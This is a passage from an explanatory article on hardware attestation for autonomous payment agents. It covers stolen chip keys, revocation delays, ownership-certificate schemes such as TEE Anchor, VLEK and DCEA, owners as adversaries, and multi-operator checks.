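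where *D* is the time until the verifier downloads the new revocation list and *A* is the life of a credential already issued. Suppose the maker needs 92 days to learn of the theft and revoke the key, and the verifier updates its list daily. With one-hour credentials the attacker has 93 days and one hour, and with five-minute credentials 93 days and five minutes.

A stolen key may go unnoticed for a long time. All reports signed with it trace back to the same chip, so an issuer could become suspicious if a thousand agents claimed to run there. A careful attacker would stop at a few hundred, since a large server can legitimately run that many confidential virtual machines. Revocation also cuts off every legitimate agent on the chip.

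Heartbeats can still help, because forging a report doesn't let an attacker produce the importer's heartbeats, which the importer signs with its own key. But the attacker can enrol a false parent agent and use it to sign heartbeats for false child agents.

A stolen key compromises one chip, but a break in a signature algorithm could compromise every chip that depends on it, because attackers could compute private keys from public ones. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could do this to the signature algorithms in common use today. A website can change algorithms by installing new software, but a chip may check its own firmware with an algorithm and a maker's key that are permanently built in. If the maker can't replace them safely with an update, the owner has to replace the chip, and the agent loses any key that can't be moved off it. NIST has published newer signature standards designed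 to resist quantum computers, and a bank choosing attestation hardware now could ask whether it supports them.

### Proving who owns the machine

Since nobody can repair the memory encryption in existing chips, several proposals try to keep attackers away from the machines that matter. An attestation report shows that a chip is genuine, but not whether it is in a guarded data centre or someone's home. For example, Google publishes the start-up firmware for its confidential virtual machines. The post from Ritual's employee points out that anyone can run that firmware on an Intel server at home and get a report that looks exactly like one from Google's cloud.

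Sakurai proposes TEE Anchor, which adds a second certificate. Every processor with a current TEE has a unique chip identifier, which appears either in its reports or in the maker's certificate for its attestation key. The organisation that runs a server signs a certificate for that identifier. The bank checks a report in the usual way, then compares the chip identifier with the one in the organisation's certificate.

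An attacker can download a cloud company's certificate, which is public, but can't make it match a different chip. Forging a report with a stolen key doesn't help, because the chip maker's certificate ties that key to the chip it came from. The organisation can also revoke the certificate of a server it has sold or lost, without waiting for the chip maker.

The check added 5.5 milliseconds on SGX and about 5.2 milliseconds on Intel TDX, where ordinary verification takes long enough that this is a 36% increase. For an agent that proved itself before each of 200 daily payments, the check would add about one second a day. Sakurai also tested the method with data for Arm's TEE, but used an emulator because no production hardware was available.

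Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements work in much the same way, but they use a different identifier and cover only Intel's TEEs. Ritual's employee complained that Intel had not yet released the tools. According to Sakurai, Intel was shipping them with its attestation software by late August 2026.

AMD's VLEK (Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key) replaces the chip's usual attestation key with one that AMD certifies for a particular cloud company. An attestation report signed with a VLEK shows which company's cloud the report came from. AMD intends VLEKs for cloud companies, so the importer probably couldn't get one for a server in its own office.

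Rezabek and colleagues proposed Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which uses a TPM. The TEE's report attests to a key in a virtual TPM on the host, and the cloud company certifies that TPM as its own. Some versions add a signed statement from the machine's physical TPM. DCEA is designed to work even if the hypervisor is hostile, but the bank has to trust a second kind of hardware, which has its own weaknesses. Sakurai cites TPM-Fail, an earlier attack on TPMs that needed no physical access.

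| Repair | Who vouches for the machine | Where it works | What it assumes about the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation, for its own chips | Intel, AMD and Arm TEEs | Guards its machines, buys untampered ones and signs only for those |
| Intel's ownership endorsements | Any owner, for its own chips | Intel SGX and TDX | The same |
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, for a registered cloud company | AMD SEV-SNP | Guards its machines and installs the key only on those |
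| DCEA | A cloud company, through a TPM | TEEs on hosts with a suitable TPM | Guards its machines and certifies only its own TPMs, though the hypervisor may be hostile |

A hosting company's certification of a chip is reliable only if the server was untampered when the company bought it. An attacker could extract a server's attestation key and then sell the server to a reputable hosting company. If that company certified the chip, the attacker's forged reports would match the certificate. Sakurai suggests resetting the machine's identity when it arrives. On Intel servers, a factory reset creates a new platform identifier, so endorsements of the old one no longer apply.

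Few providers covered every case when Ritual's employee compared them. Microsoft's Azure signs a statement that a virtual machine is running in its cloud. AWS's Nitro system includes one in every attestation, though Nitro doesn't encrypt memory the way Intel's and AMD's TEEs do. Google had no such statement for its ordinary confidential virtual machines, and neither did the hosting companies OVH and OpenMetal. If the importer rented a server from one of them, the bank couldn't distinguish it from a server in an attacker's garage.

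Ownership certificates also do little against the software attacks. If an intruder gains control of a cloud company's hypervisor and BIOS and then uses Mior, the certificate still matches because the machine really belongs to the company. Only AMD's patch helps against this attack.

### When the owner is the adversary

All four repairs replace trust in the chip with trust in whoever has it. That is reasonable if the importer rents from a large cloud company and is worried about outsiders. Such companies have guards, biometric locks and cameras, and an insider would have to smuggle in an interposer and fit it without anyone noticing. Ritual's employee quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, as arguing that one whistleblower could destroy a cloud company's business, so the company has good reason not to steal from its customers.

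The bank's position is different if the importer runs the agent on its own server. The bank may want attestation because it doesn't fully trust the importer. For example, it may have offered a higher payment limit on condition that no employee can override the agent's checks. The importer has the server, the administrator's password and all the time it needs. It can extract the attestation key, sign a truthful certificate that the chip belongs to it, and send the bank forged reports, all with valid signatures. The developers who impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents would have been in the importer's position.

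A cloud company could also act under a government's orders. It controls the network and firmware around the TEE, and chip makers know either the attestation keys or the secrets from which the chips derive them. A government with power over both the cloud company and the chip maker might obtain everything it needed without sending anyone to the data centre. Ritual's employee calls part of this argument speculative, and there is no public evidence that any government has done this.

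An outside witness can help if the owner can't be trusted. The Proof of Cloud alliance, a group of independent organisations, sends people to verify that a provider has a particular chip and records the result in a shared registry. The bank then depends on the witnesses and on the provider's security after they leave. Checking chips one at a time is also slow.

The bank could instead require several unrelated operators to run the same check and refuse the payment if their answers differ. Adding operators makes a false payment less likely but a leak of the importer's invoices more likely. Suppose there are three operators, each with an independent 5% chance of being dishonest. All three would have to collude to get a false payment through, and the chance that all three are dishonest is 0.05³, or about 0.01%. But any one of them could leak the invoices, and the chance that at least one is dishonest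 is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The method also works better for a fixed rule, such as comparing an amount with a purchase order, than for a language model's judgment, because honest copies of a model may give different answers.

Several research groups are working on chips that would protect their keys even from an owner with laboratory equipment. One approach regenerates the key from tiny physical variations in the silicon, and probing the chip tends to destroy those variations. Ritual's employee expects such hardware to take years.
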